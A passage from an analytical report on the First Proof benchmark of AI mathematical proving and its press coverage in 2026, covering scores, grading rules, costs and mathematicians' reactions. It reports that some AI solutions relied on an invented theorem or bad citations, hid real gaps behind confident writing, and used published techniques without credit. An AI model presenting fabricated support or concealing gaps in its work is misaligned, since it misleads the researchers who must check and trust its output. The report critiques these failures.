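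| Failures | One success from a collection of unstated size | All 39 solutions and one missing answer |
| Cost | No price in the announcement | A total for each system |
| Human help | None before the proof, by OpenAI's account | None possible during the run |
| Overlap with literature | New result from known tools | Unpublished problems, some close to published proofs |
| Comparison of models | One internal model | Four systems on the same ten problems |

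OpenAI does better here than Tao's general complaint suggests, since it published the prompt and the raw answer. Adamczewski and Bloom think First Proof may have too few problems, and that they may be too easy for current systems. Ten problems are also unlikely to reveal that a model can occasionally do something extraordinary. If one run in a few hundred produces a result worthy of the *Annals*, a test like First Proof will almost certainly miss it, while a company working through a long list of open problems will find it.

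### How did the press put the two stories side by side?

In Nature, Castelvecchi mentions the Erdős result in one sentence, in the third paragraph, and credits it to "a chatbot" made by OpenAI. The article does not explain that this was an unreleased model, different from the one OpenAI entered in First Proof. A reader could easily suppose that the same product had solved an 80-year-old problem and then, a few weeks later, lost to people on easier ones.

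Johnson avoided this in The Washington Post by calling the solver "an internal model". She told the Erdős story first, then contrasted the companies' announcements with mathematicians' own experience, and then turned to First Proof. She added that the organizers started First Proof partly to take back control of the story from the companies. Of the three reports, hers comes closest to explaining why both results could be true.

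Gulf News also credited "an OpenAI chatbot", and was the only one of the three to rank the achievements. Husain called the Erdős solution a genuine feat and wrote that First Proof's results did not diminish it. But he said they "put it in perspective", because solving an old puzzle is very different from solving a brand-new research problem.

### Is an old puzzle easier than a new problem?

Husain's distinction has some merit. An old problem usually has decades of published work around it, which a model may have seen in training. The unit distance proof depends on published papers about class field towers, and Victor Wang, another of the companion paper's authors, thinks the model's reasoning shows that it probably drew on them. First Proof's problems had never appeared in public, so a system had less relevant work to draw on, although the solutions to Problem 2 show that there could still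 be a great deal.

In other respects, Erdős's old conjecture was the harder kind of problem. Nobody knew whether it was true, or whether anyone could settle it with existing mathematics. First Proof's entrants knew that each problem had a solution of at most eight pages.

The unit distance problem had also resisted far more effort than the First Proof problems. Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Of the First Proof contributors who said how long their problems took, the slowest needed four to five months. If effort is any guide, Husain has the comparison backwards, and the May result puts the June failures in perspective at least as much as the reverse.

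Effort is only a rough guide to difficulty, however. Most of the work on the unit distance problem probably went into trying to prove something false, so the counterexample was easier to find than the problem's 80-year history suggests. Age can be an even weaker guide for less famous problems. *From Solvers to Research* warns against mistaking obscurity for difficulty, and some Erdős problems stayed open for decades mainly because hardly anyone had tried them. Bloom included the unit distance problem in a "Top 10" list in April partly to show that not all Erdős problems had been neglected.

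Problems also don't divide neatly into old puzzles and new research. Erdős's question was a new research problem in 1946. When OpenAI published its attempts at First Proof's February batch, it noted that at least a couple of those problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

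## How did mathematicians read the results?

Most of the mathematicians who commented in June thought the AI systems had done some real mathematics and that it took a lot of work to establish whether their proofs could be trusted. Their worries about what this meant for research and who would control the tools varied more. Nearly all the mathematicians reporters interviewed had a connection to First Proof, so their views are well informed but not independent.

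| Mathematician | Connection to First Proof |
|---|---|
| Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Lauren Williams | Organizers |
| Johannes Schmitt | Helped build ProofCouncil |
| Terence Tao | Worked on the UCLA harness |
| Sébastien Bubeck | Works for OpenAI and was the contact for its entry |
| Martin Hairer | Helped set the February problems |
| Jeremy Avigad | Heads the institute that hosts First Proof's public forum |
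| Kevin Barreto | None reported |

These connections don't all create the same incentives. The entrants stood to gain if AI looked capable. The organizers mainly needed the test to look fair and informative, which it could do whatever the scores were.

### Climbing and jumping

In a statement Johnson quoted, the organizers wrote that some solutions were "correct, complete, and novel" and that the weaknesses of others were useful for researchers to understand. Hairer told Johnson that everybody was impressed, calling that "the easy question", and then described what bothered him.

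Tao was more interested in what kind of ability the systems had. He told Johnson that the models keep improving, but that human experts are like mountain climbers while AI tools jump. He had explained this comparison more fully before the June test, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Terence Tao*. There he compared mathematics to a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high and some cliffs a mile high. People climb by marking routes and finding handholds partway up, from which they can help others. AI tools are like machines that can jump two meters, higher than any human, but sometimes crash or go in the wrong direction. Tao said they can clear the low walls but are bad at making partial progress and building on it.

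Many of the June failures fit this description, because the systems tried to get past the hardest step with one sentence or a bad citation. The harnesses fit it less well. ProofCouncil proved a new family of cases in Problem 3, and UCLA's attempt at Problem 5 listed conditions, any one of which would have completed the proof, which is close to what Tao meant by finding an intermediate stage. A harness also carries a draft from one round to the next, so it can make some progress in steps. The analogy seems to suit a chatbot on its own better than the kind of software Tao's team had built around one.

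Tao also told Patel that in systematic studies, an AI tool succeeded on perhaps 1% or 2% of Erdős problems. He expected mathematicians who tried the tools on their own favorite problems to see similar rates. In June, the three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro passed in 16 of 29 attempts. This doesn't refute Tao, because he was talking about famous, difficult problems and First Proof used only problems with short proofs. But a lemma is more like a First Proof problem, so for a mathematician who wants help with one, an estimate of 1% or 2% would have been much too low.

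Schmitt had blamed the failures on missing ideas and unfinished details, while Williams had blamed them on the unsolved problems' distance from the published literature. Tamara Kolda had reached a view like Williams's in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, after the February round. She thought AI's chance of solving a problem was roughly proportional to how common the general approach was in the literature. Kolda, an applied mathematician, had contributed one of the two problems that public models solved in the organizers' own trial.

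The explanations are compatible, because an unexpected idea is usually one that the literature doesn't suggest, but they would lead to different forecasts. If the systems mostly fail on details, longer runs and better checking might be enough, while it is less clear what would supply a missing idea. Three unsolved problems are too few to decide between the explanations.

Schmitt told Castelvecchi that his team had asked mathematicians for problems to help tune ProofCouncil, and that within days it received 30 from people who were "very curious and open-minded".

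### Can anyone trust the proofs?

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its answers for about $12 each.

Hairer made the same complaint from a user's point of view. He told Johnson that AI doesn't always get a proof right and that "it's actually quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". He also complained that it doesn't write "in an honest way". The article doesn't explain this complaint, which is odd because the software has no obvious intention to deceive anyone.

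Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), based on his July lecture, suggests what Hairer may have meant. People who write up a proof usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, a change of notation or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can use this "natural friction", as Tao calls it, to see where to slow down. AI can remove it, making the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

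On this view, a proof can be correct in every line and still mislead the reader about where the difficulty lies. The June referees often had a worse problem, because the smooth writing hid a real gap. Similar complaints continued through the fall. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), published in November, cites mathematicians who object that AI proofs dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans". The study also found that AI and human proofs are more likely to differ when a statement's proof is more complex. If that holds generally, the AI proofs that are hardest to check will also tend to be the least familiar.

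Hairer recommends treating AI output as raw material. According to *From Solvers to Research*, he advises checking it adversarially, tracing its sources, rewriting it in one's own words and disclosing any AI use that affects the mathematics. These steps are sensible, but they take up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

### Why credit matters

Williams was harshest about the lack of citations. She told Castelvecchi that it was "egregious" and told Scientific American that if a human had done the same, "one might call it plagiarism". She hopes mathematicians can press AI companies to make their products comply with scientific ethics.

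A missing citation doesn't make a proof invalid, but universities hire and promote mathematicians largely for results that carry their names, and funders use the same record. A mathematician whose method appears uncredited in other people's papers loses some of the evidence that the method was useful. Citations also help readers check a proof, because they have to look up the exact statement of any earlier theorem it relies on. Several of the June solutions failed because the cited source didn't contain the claimed result.

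Kolda said that both AI solutions to her February problem used a published technique that was not in her own proof, and neither gave a source. Only the similarity between the two solutions made her suspect that the technique was already known, and she had to do her own "detective work" to find its source. If she had seen only one solution, she might have credited the AI system with a new idea.

"Plagiarism" normally implies that somebody is to blame, and here it isn't obvious who. OpenAI trained the base model and the university teams wrote the harnesses, but nobody at either chose to copy Richard Schwartz's labels. Tao would hold the person who publishes the proof responsible. He proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attribution. By that standard, a pass in June wasn't enough to justify publication, because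 First Proof's editors had told referees not to fail a correct solution over its citations.

### What the test left out

Barreto wanted internal models tested and Williams preferred public ones, which reflects their different aims. Testing public models makes sense for someone deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT. Testing internal models would have given a young mathematician a better idea of what to expect in a year, but outsiders could not have repeated the test.

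Avigad, of Carnegie Mellon University, commented on the method rather than the scores, telling Castelvecchi that the organizers had made the second batch "more controlled and systematic" than the first. Castelvecchi didn't mention that Avigad's institute was about to host the forum for First Proof's public problems. This link hardly weakens the remark, since anyone can compare the published rules for the two rounds.

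The organizers openly acknowledged a bigger omission, finding good questions and frameworks, which Abouzaid and colleagues consider at least as important as proving things. They compared mathematics to conceptual art, in which an artist must have the idea before carrying it out. Williams told Johnson that a geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on Earth, but probably nobody would learn much from the answer.

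Bubeck agreed that this is where the models are weak. He told Johnson that when he works on a problem it is "part of a broader program", while the models don't understand why they are doing what they are doing. His admission carries some weight because he works for OpenAI, although it is also a reassuring thing to tell a profession that fears for its future. Kolda made much the same point in February, writing that her human collaborators argue about whether a question is the right one, while an AI system has no opinion on whether it makes sense.

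The evidence on this point is only anecdotal. Srivastava told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and "one of them was really good". Gilbert describes a similar experiment at the workshop where contributors prepared their problems. A junior professor uploaded several recent papers in his field and asked the models for follow-up questions. To everyone's surprise, answering one of them would have been worth a paper. The professor was "stunned, excited, and demoralized all at the same time".

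One good question in 100 may not be a poor rate, since nobody has counted how many bad ones a mathematician thinks of first. The harder part may be recognizing the good one, which a person did in both stories. Gilbert also mentions that contributors reworded their problems to get the most out of the models, and that one of them found AI could solve his once he had phrased it suitably. People had therefore done some of the framing before the AI systems received the problems.

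### Money and control

Abouzaid worried about research budgets. He told Scientific American, "I truly believe this is an economic question", and said he could imagine grant proposals with large budget lines for tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models.

Judging by the June costs, whether mathematicians can afford to use these systems probably depends on which one becomes the standard tool. A research group that tried 100 problems a year would spend about $1,200 at ChatGPT's average cost, which most grants could cover, but nearly $32,000 at ProofCouncil's. If the more expensive systems keep solving problems that the cheap ones can't, well-funded mathematicians will have an advantage that has little to do with talent. In October the organizers again raised the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research, according to First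 Proof.

Many mathematicians had already put their names to a broader set of worries. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out on 2 June, eight days before First Proof's results, and grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands the previous September. A working group of 16 wrote it, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the number of signatories later passed 2,600. The group identified five threats:

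- AI produces plausible but wrong proofs faster than reviewers can deal with them.
- Models draw on published work without crediting it.
- Jobs and funding may come to depend on access to AI.
- Companies announce results in press releases before mathematicians can evaluate them.
- Researchers may choose questions because AI can handle them, rather than because they matter.

The declaration makes 23 recommendations, none of which is a ban on AI. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, search actively for the sources of the AI's ideas, and take full responsibility for what they publish. It asks professional societies to insist on peer review and support public laboratories independent of industry, and it asks governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing. It also opposes the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance, issues well outside the scope of First Proof.

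Support for the declaration is weak evidence of how capable someone thinks AI is. Schmitt and David Holmes both helped write it, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Holmes as a member of the ProofCouncil team in October. Tao called the declaration an excellent starting point. The press release, Silicon Reckoner's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026), quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist. He also supports the declaration, but he thinks about his mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. He compared mathematical ideas to children, whom he wouldn't want AI to educate.

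The working group also warned that company announcements lead to simplified press reports, which exaggerate the role of automated tools and neglect the human work behind them. It advised policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on "popular reporting of mathematical results". The group seems to have had only pro-AI hype in mind, but its advice applies equally to headlines that understate how well AI did.

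Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician who helped write the declaration and runs the blog Silicon Reckoner, had seen First Proof as a chance for better coverage. In February, introducing Kolda's essay, he wrote that mathematicians were "finally calling the industry's bluff". For once, he said, the media could report on a project about AI and mathematics that was "not sponsored by the industry", and he noticed a markedly different tone. But by June, OpenAI and Anthropic had both given First Proof money, though without conditions.

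Harris liked the articles better than some of their headlines. A New York Times article about mathematicians testing AI also circulated under a title in which they were trying to "educate" it. Harris blamed an "incorrigible editor" who, he said, had missed the point of First Proof. He made a similar complaint about an alternative Scientific American title in which AI was moving closer to "transforming math". Both headlines were favorable to AI, while most of the June ones were unfavorable. In both months, other people reduced mathematicians' careful answers to a few words.

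### Who was trying to win?

Mathematicians sometimes talked about First Proof as a contest, but usually not as one between people and machines. Gilbert wrote that OpenAI "wants to 'win' this", and linked this to its plans to go public. She described "quite a bit of 'us vs them'" at the workshop, where "them" meant the AI companies. She half-jokingly listed the resulting advice to colleagues: don't join the companies, and don't test your questions on their existing software or run your proofs through it.

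Gilbert's account explains why the contributors cared so much about the rules, though she was one participant among many and some of what she reports is openly gossip. She compared the situation to drug companies sponsoring or designing trials of their own products, and thought that trillions of dollars might depend on bragging rights. The contributors also discussed whether they should be paid. Mathematicians usually regard problems as belonging to the community and share them for free, but unpublished research problems are valuable data to an AI company.

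The people in the room didn't feel like a winning team either. The junior professor was the most open about being frightened, and his colleagues reassured him that he would get tenure. The group talked about what they would do if AI put them out of work. Gilbert said the experience had left her curious and fascinated after a period of burnout.

In public, the organizers described the test as a measurement. At a webinar before the results came out, Srivastava called it "a very clean experiment" and said he hadn't known what to expect. Williams was excited to have something closer to "a proper benchmark". Tao did compare AI with people directly, but the jumping machines in his analogy beat every human at one thing and lose to human experts at another. Within the mathematical world, the one-line summary in Aperiodical's news feed came closest to the headlines, though it didn't go as far as Husain's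 "humans won".

Tao's essay also gives a reason why mathematicians might not care much about the score. He summarizes the June results without comparing AI with people. He then asks readers to suppose, whether or not they like the idea, that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level work, and to consider what mathematics is for. His list of goals includes solving problems, understanding the world, training students and sustaining a community. In the past, progress on one of these usually helped the rest, so mathematicians could treat a solved problem as a sign of general progress. AI could break that link by producing correct proofs faster than anyone can check, explain or absorb them, so even a perfect score of ten might not add much to mathematicians' understanding.

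Mathematicians' opinions of AI's capability kept changing after June. *From Solvers to Research* notes that in an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin had described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of solutions to open problems, and *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the blog collection Proofs and Prompts, recorded mathematicians' reactions over the next few days. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote that he was "stunned". He found that OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems both used a favorite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field.

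## Did the next round bear out the June headlines?

In the results First Proof published on 14 October 2026, the best AI system solved nine of ten new problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no added harness, solved seven, and every problem was solved by at least one system. The results came less than four months after Gulf News announced that humans had won.

A later score shows that the June headlines soon stopped being a fair guide to what publicly available AI could do, but it can't show that they were wrong when they appeared.

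### Five systems, ten new problems

First Proof ran the systems between 2 and 5 October. As in June, each had 24 hours, one attempt at each problem and no human help, and could call only publicly available models. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the entrants, and *From Solvers to Research* gives all five scores.

| Entrant | Developer | Models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
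| ProofCouncil | IMProofBench team | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no added harness | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Team led by Yuanjie Ren | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Liam Price, the amateur who had solved an Erdős problem with ChatGPT earlier in the year, had joined the ProofCouncil team. OpenAI and Anthropic had again donated to First Proof without conditions. This time both had also entered systems, whereas only one donor had done so in June.

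Jiang and colleagues report that scores varied by problem. Every system except Humanize earned full marks on the problems about rhizomic topology and hyperfield cubes. Only ProofCouncil solved the problems on flow entropy and Tyurin mirrors. Its one failure was a problem on geodesic boundaries, which Ansatz, the newer UCLA harness, also failed to solve after using about 83 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra passed that problem with an average score of 0.67 out of 1, in a run that cost an average of $3.60 a problem.

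GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost $36, 69% less than the June run of OpenAI's model. ProofCouncil's cost $1,888, 41% less than its own run in June. Both entrants also solved more problems.

First Proof concludes that extra computing can improve significantly on a single query to GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil's score fits that conclusion, but its harness also used models from Anthropic and Google, and *From Solvers to Research* cautions that comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Running GPT-6 Astra about 52 times would have cost as much as ProofCouncil's run, and would be a fairer comparison if there were a reliable way to pick out the correct answers.

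Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

First Proof concludes in its press release that "open-weight systems are far behind", but one model in one harness is too little evidence for that. The reviewers' comparison suggests that the model was weak, but the harness may have contributed, and Princeton's entry in June showed how hard it is to separate the two. The organizers plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

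### What changed in the grading?

Thirty experts again graded anonymized solutions, this time at Carnegie Mellon's Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics on 8 and 9 October. First Proof had changed several rules.

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | One overall verdict | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
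| Standard for a pass | "Essentially flawless" or "minor revisions" | Average correctness score of at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
| Wrong answers | No penalty | Negative marks |

Exposition is the quality of the writing, and attribution is whether a solution credits the earlier work it relies on. A pass probably means much the same in both rounds, since both standards allow small, easily corrected errors and a correct proof doesn't fail under either because of its citations.

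The problems are harder to compare. A 12-page limit allows longer proofs, which could make the higher scores more impressive, but a long proof can be more routine than a short one that depends on an unexpected idea. The models had also changed, and none of the June versions attempted the October problems. *From Solvers to Research* rightly advises against pooling the two rounds into a single success rate.

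The most useful change in the October rules was negative marks for wrong answers. A blank answer, or one declared partial, scored zero, so leaving a problem blank was better than bluffing. On June's Problem 4, ProofCouncil's admittedly incomplete answer and ChatGPT's answer, which used an invented theorem, both got a "reject". Under the October rules, ProofCouncil's answer would have scored higher.

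Siege submitted nothing for some of the problems, which saved the referees from reading proofs that might well have been wrong. A count of passes doesn't reflect this. A mathematician might prefer a system with three correct proofs and several blanks to one with four correct proofs and six convincing but wrong ones, although the second would rank higher in the table.

### Correct proofs, poor papers

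The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. First Proof says the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before. The size of the improvement is unclear because the June referees noted citation problems in their comments but did not score them.

The writing was still weak. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four solutions, but about a third of its solutions had negative average scores. At most seven of its nine correct proofs had adequate citations, so at least two would have needed better citations before anyone could responsibly publish them.

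These findings support the cautious parts of the June coverage better than the scores do. Scientific American had called language models useful but "deeply flawed" assistants for research. In October the models made fewer mathematical mistakes, but readers still had good reason to complain about how they credited the sources of their arguments.

### How much can ten problems establish?

Suppose the ten problems are a random draw from a very large pool of similar ones, and each system would solve some fixed share of the pool. A score out of ten gives only a rough estimate of that share. A 95% Wilson interval is a range of shares reasonably compatible with the score. If testers drew ten problems many times and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share.

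| Score | Entrant in October | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | ProofCouncil | 60–98% |
| 7 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra | 40–89% |
| 4 of 10 | MerLean | 17–69% |
| 3 of 10 | Siege | 11–60% |
| 0 of 10 | Humanize | 0–28% |

Both of the top two scores are consistent with a system that could solve anywhere from 60% to 89% of the problem pool. A system that could solve 80% of the pool would score exactly seven in about 20% of such tests and exactly nine in about 27%, so two equally good systems could easily have scored as far apart as ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra did.

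Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good, but these two tried the same problems, so we can also compare them problem by problem. Both passed the same six. Of the other four, ProofCouncil passed three and GPT-6 Astra passed one. If a coin toss had decided which system passed each of those four, a split at least that uneven would happen five times in eight. The October round therefore gives very little evidence that ProofCouncil was better than the model on its own.

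The evidence for improvement since June is somewhat stronger. By First Proof's October count, ProofCouncil went from seven passes in June to nine in October, for a total of 16 on 20 problems. If those 16 passes were distributed at random among the 20 problems, October would have at least two more than June about 29% of the time. For OpenAI's model, which went from five to seven, the figure is about 32%. June's published decisions give ProofCouncil only six passes, and starting from six, a gap of at least three would occur about 15% of the time. None of these results is statistically convincing by itself, and the calculations all assume that the two sets of problems were equally hard.

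Ten problems are enough to separate systems that differ greatly in performance. Humanize's range ends at 28%, well below the low ends of the ranges for ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra.

The same calculation makes June's "C–" look even less certain. Seven passes in ten, the count that earns that grade, are consistent with a true pass rate anywhere from 40% to 89%, or from an F to a high B on a school scale. That range is too narrow, because the organizers hand-picked the problems instead of drawing them at random.

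### The public experiment

On 17 June, the day Gulf News published its "humans won" story, First Proof also began an informal experiment with a separate set of problems that anyone could try. Its *Second Batch Announcement* had promised solutions after a few days, followed by an open discussion.

First Proof now lists the experiment as past, but there seem to be no published results. It could have given a first indication of how well people do on problems they didn't write, though an informal public discussion is unlikely to produce the records that a proper human baseline needs.

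### Mathematics outside the test

Much larger results came out around the time of the October round. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results that solved, or made substantial progress on, long-standing open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Thomas Bloom called them "big news" and rated them above the May counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Bloom is not easily impressed by such announcements. When an OpenAI executive said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found existing solutions in the literature.

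On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can by constructing a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, reaches unbounded speeds in a finite time, although its total energy stays bounded.

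*From Solvers to Research* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, exchanged roughly 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it. The research model behind the discovery was internal, so First Proof's rules would have excluded it.

OpenAI's broader release of 6 October contained about 720 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that, by OpenAI's account, 63% of the families were full solutions and another 27% were solutions of special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the families. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could have issues, according to *OpenAI Math Collection*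 (2026), an index of the release's results in computer science and neighboring fields.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems. The 372 families equal about 9% of that number, and the full solutions about 6%. These aren't proper success rates, since OpenAI selected and combined the outputs, but they are far more informative than a list of successes. They also show how a system can transform a field while failing at most of what it tries. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. ProofCouncil's October average of $189 a problem falls within that range.

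One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis says they are all on its center line. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip's width on each side.

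By early December, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the full hypothesis. They posted a Lean proof that passed checking in under 48 hours, according to *Math*, an AI news page on AIAIAI.FYI. The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules were older than AI, and the institute had not decided who should get the prize money.

These events make it very hard to defend a general claim that humans outperform AI in mathematics, like the one in Nature's June headline, because human experts had worked on both Millennium problems for generations without solving them. First Proof is still a much better measure of how often a tool will prove an ordinary lemma correctly.

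### Who reported the October round?

The October results seem to have attracted little press attention. The fullest news report was apparently *Поздравляем, ИИ почти догнал математиков* (2026), published on 15 October by the Russian cybersecurity site SecurityLab, with a Spanish version. Its full headline translates as "Congratulations, AI has almost caught up with mathematicians. Get your wallets ready, free intelligence is over."

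The comparison between humans and AI returned as a race with humans slightly ahead. The article gives no human score. "Almost" presumably refers to ProofCouncil solving nine of the ten problems, which would leave humans ahead by one, but GPT-6 Astra had solved the remaining problem. If we score October the way some outlets scored June, humans beat ProofCouncil 10–9. If the AI systems may pool their answers as the human contributors did, the result is a 10–10 draw.

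SecurityLab's warning about cost is also a little misleading. It stresses that ProofCouncil cost far more than GPT-6 Astra, which is true and also concerned the organizers. But both had become cheaper since June, and $36 for seven correct proofs is still cheap. The article also credits the harness with raising Astra's score from seven to nine, but doesn't mention the other companies' models or MerLean's lower score.

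The rest of the article is careful. It reports the scores of the three systems it discusses, the weak citations and the poor writing, so a reader could form a reasonable opinion despite the headline.

The title of First Proof's own press release contrasted "frontier" systems, which solved up to nine problems, with the open-weight entrant, which solved none. This may have steered reporters away from comparisons with people, though there were too few reports to tell.

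Other mathematics writers had bigger stories to cover. On the day the results came out, Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* opened with the summer's breakthroughs and the Navier–Stokes solution. Its headline is also adversarial, but it sets AI against mathematics rather than people, and the article discusses how mathematicians should respond.

A week later *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, led with a dispute among people over a "Mathathon" planned by Caltech students, in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems. Around 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and about as many people applied to take part or judge. The two sides eventually agreed that the teams would look for better proofs of old results instead, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic remained a sponsor.

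Gulf News, WION, Nature and Scientific American do not appear to have followed their June stories with reports on the October round, although a short item would be easy to miss. Readers who learned from Husain in June that "the humans are still winning" probably had to find the new scores elsewhere.
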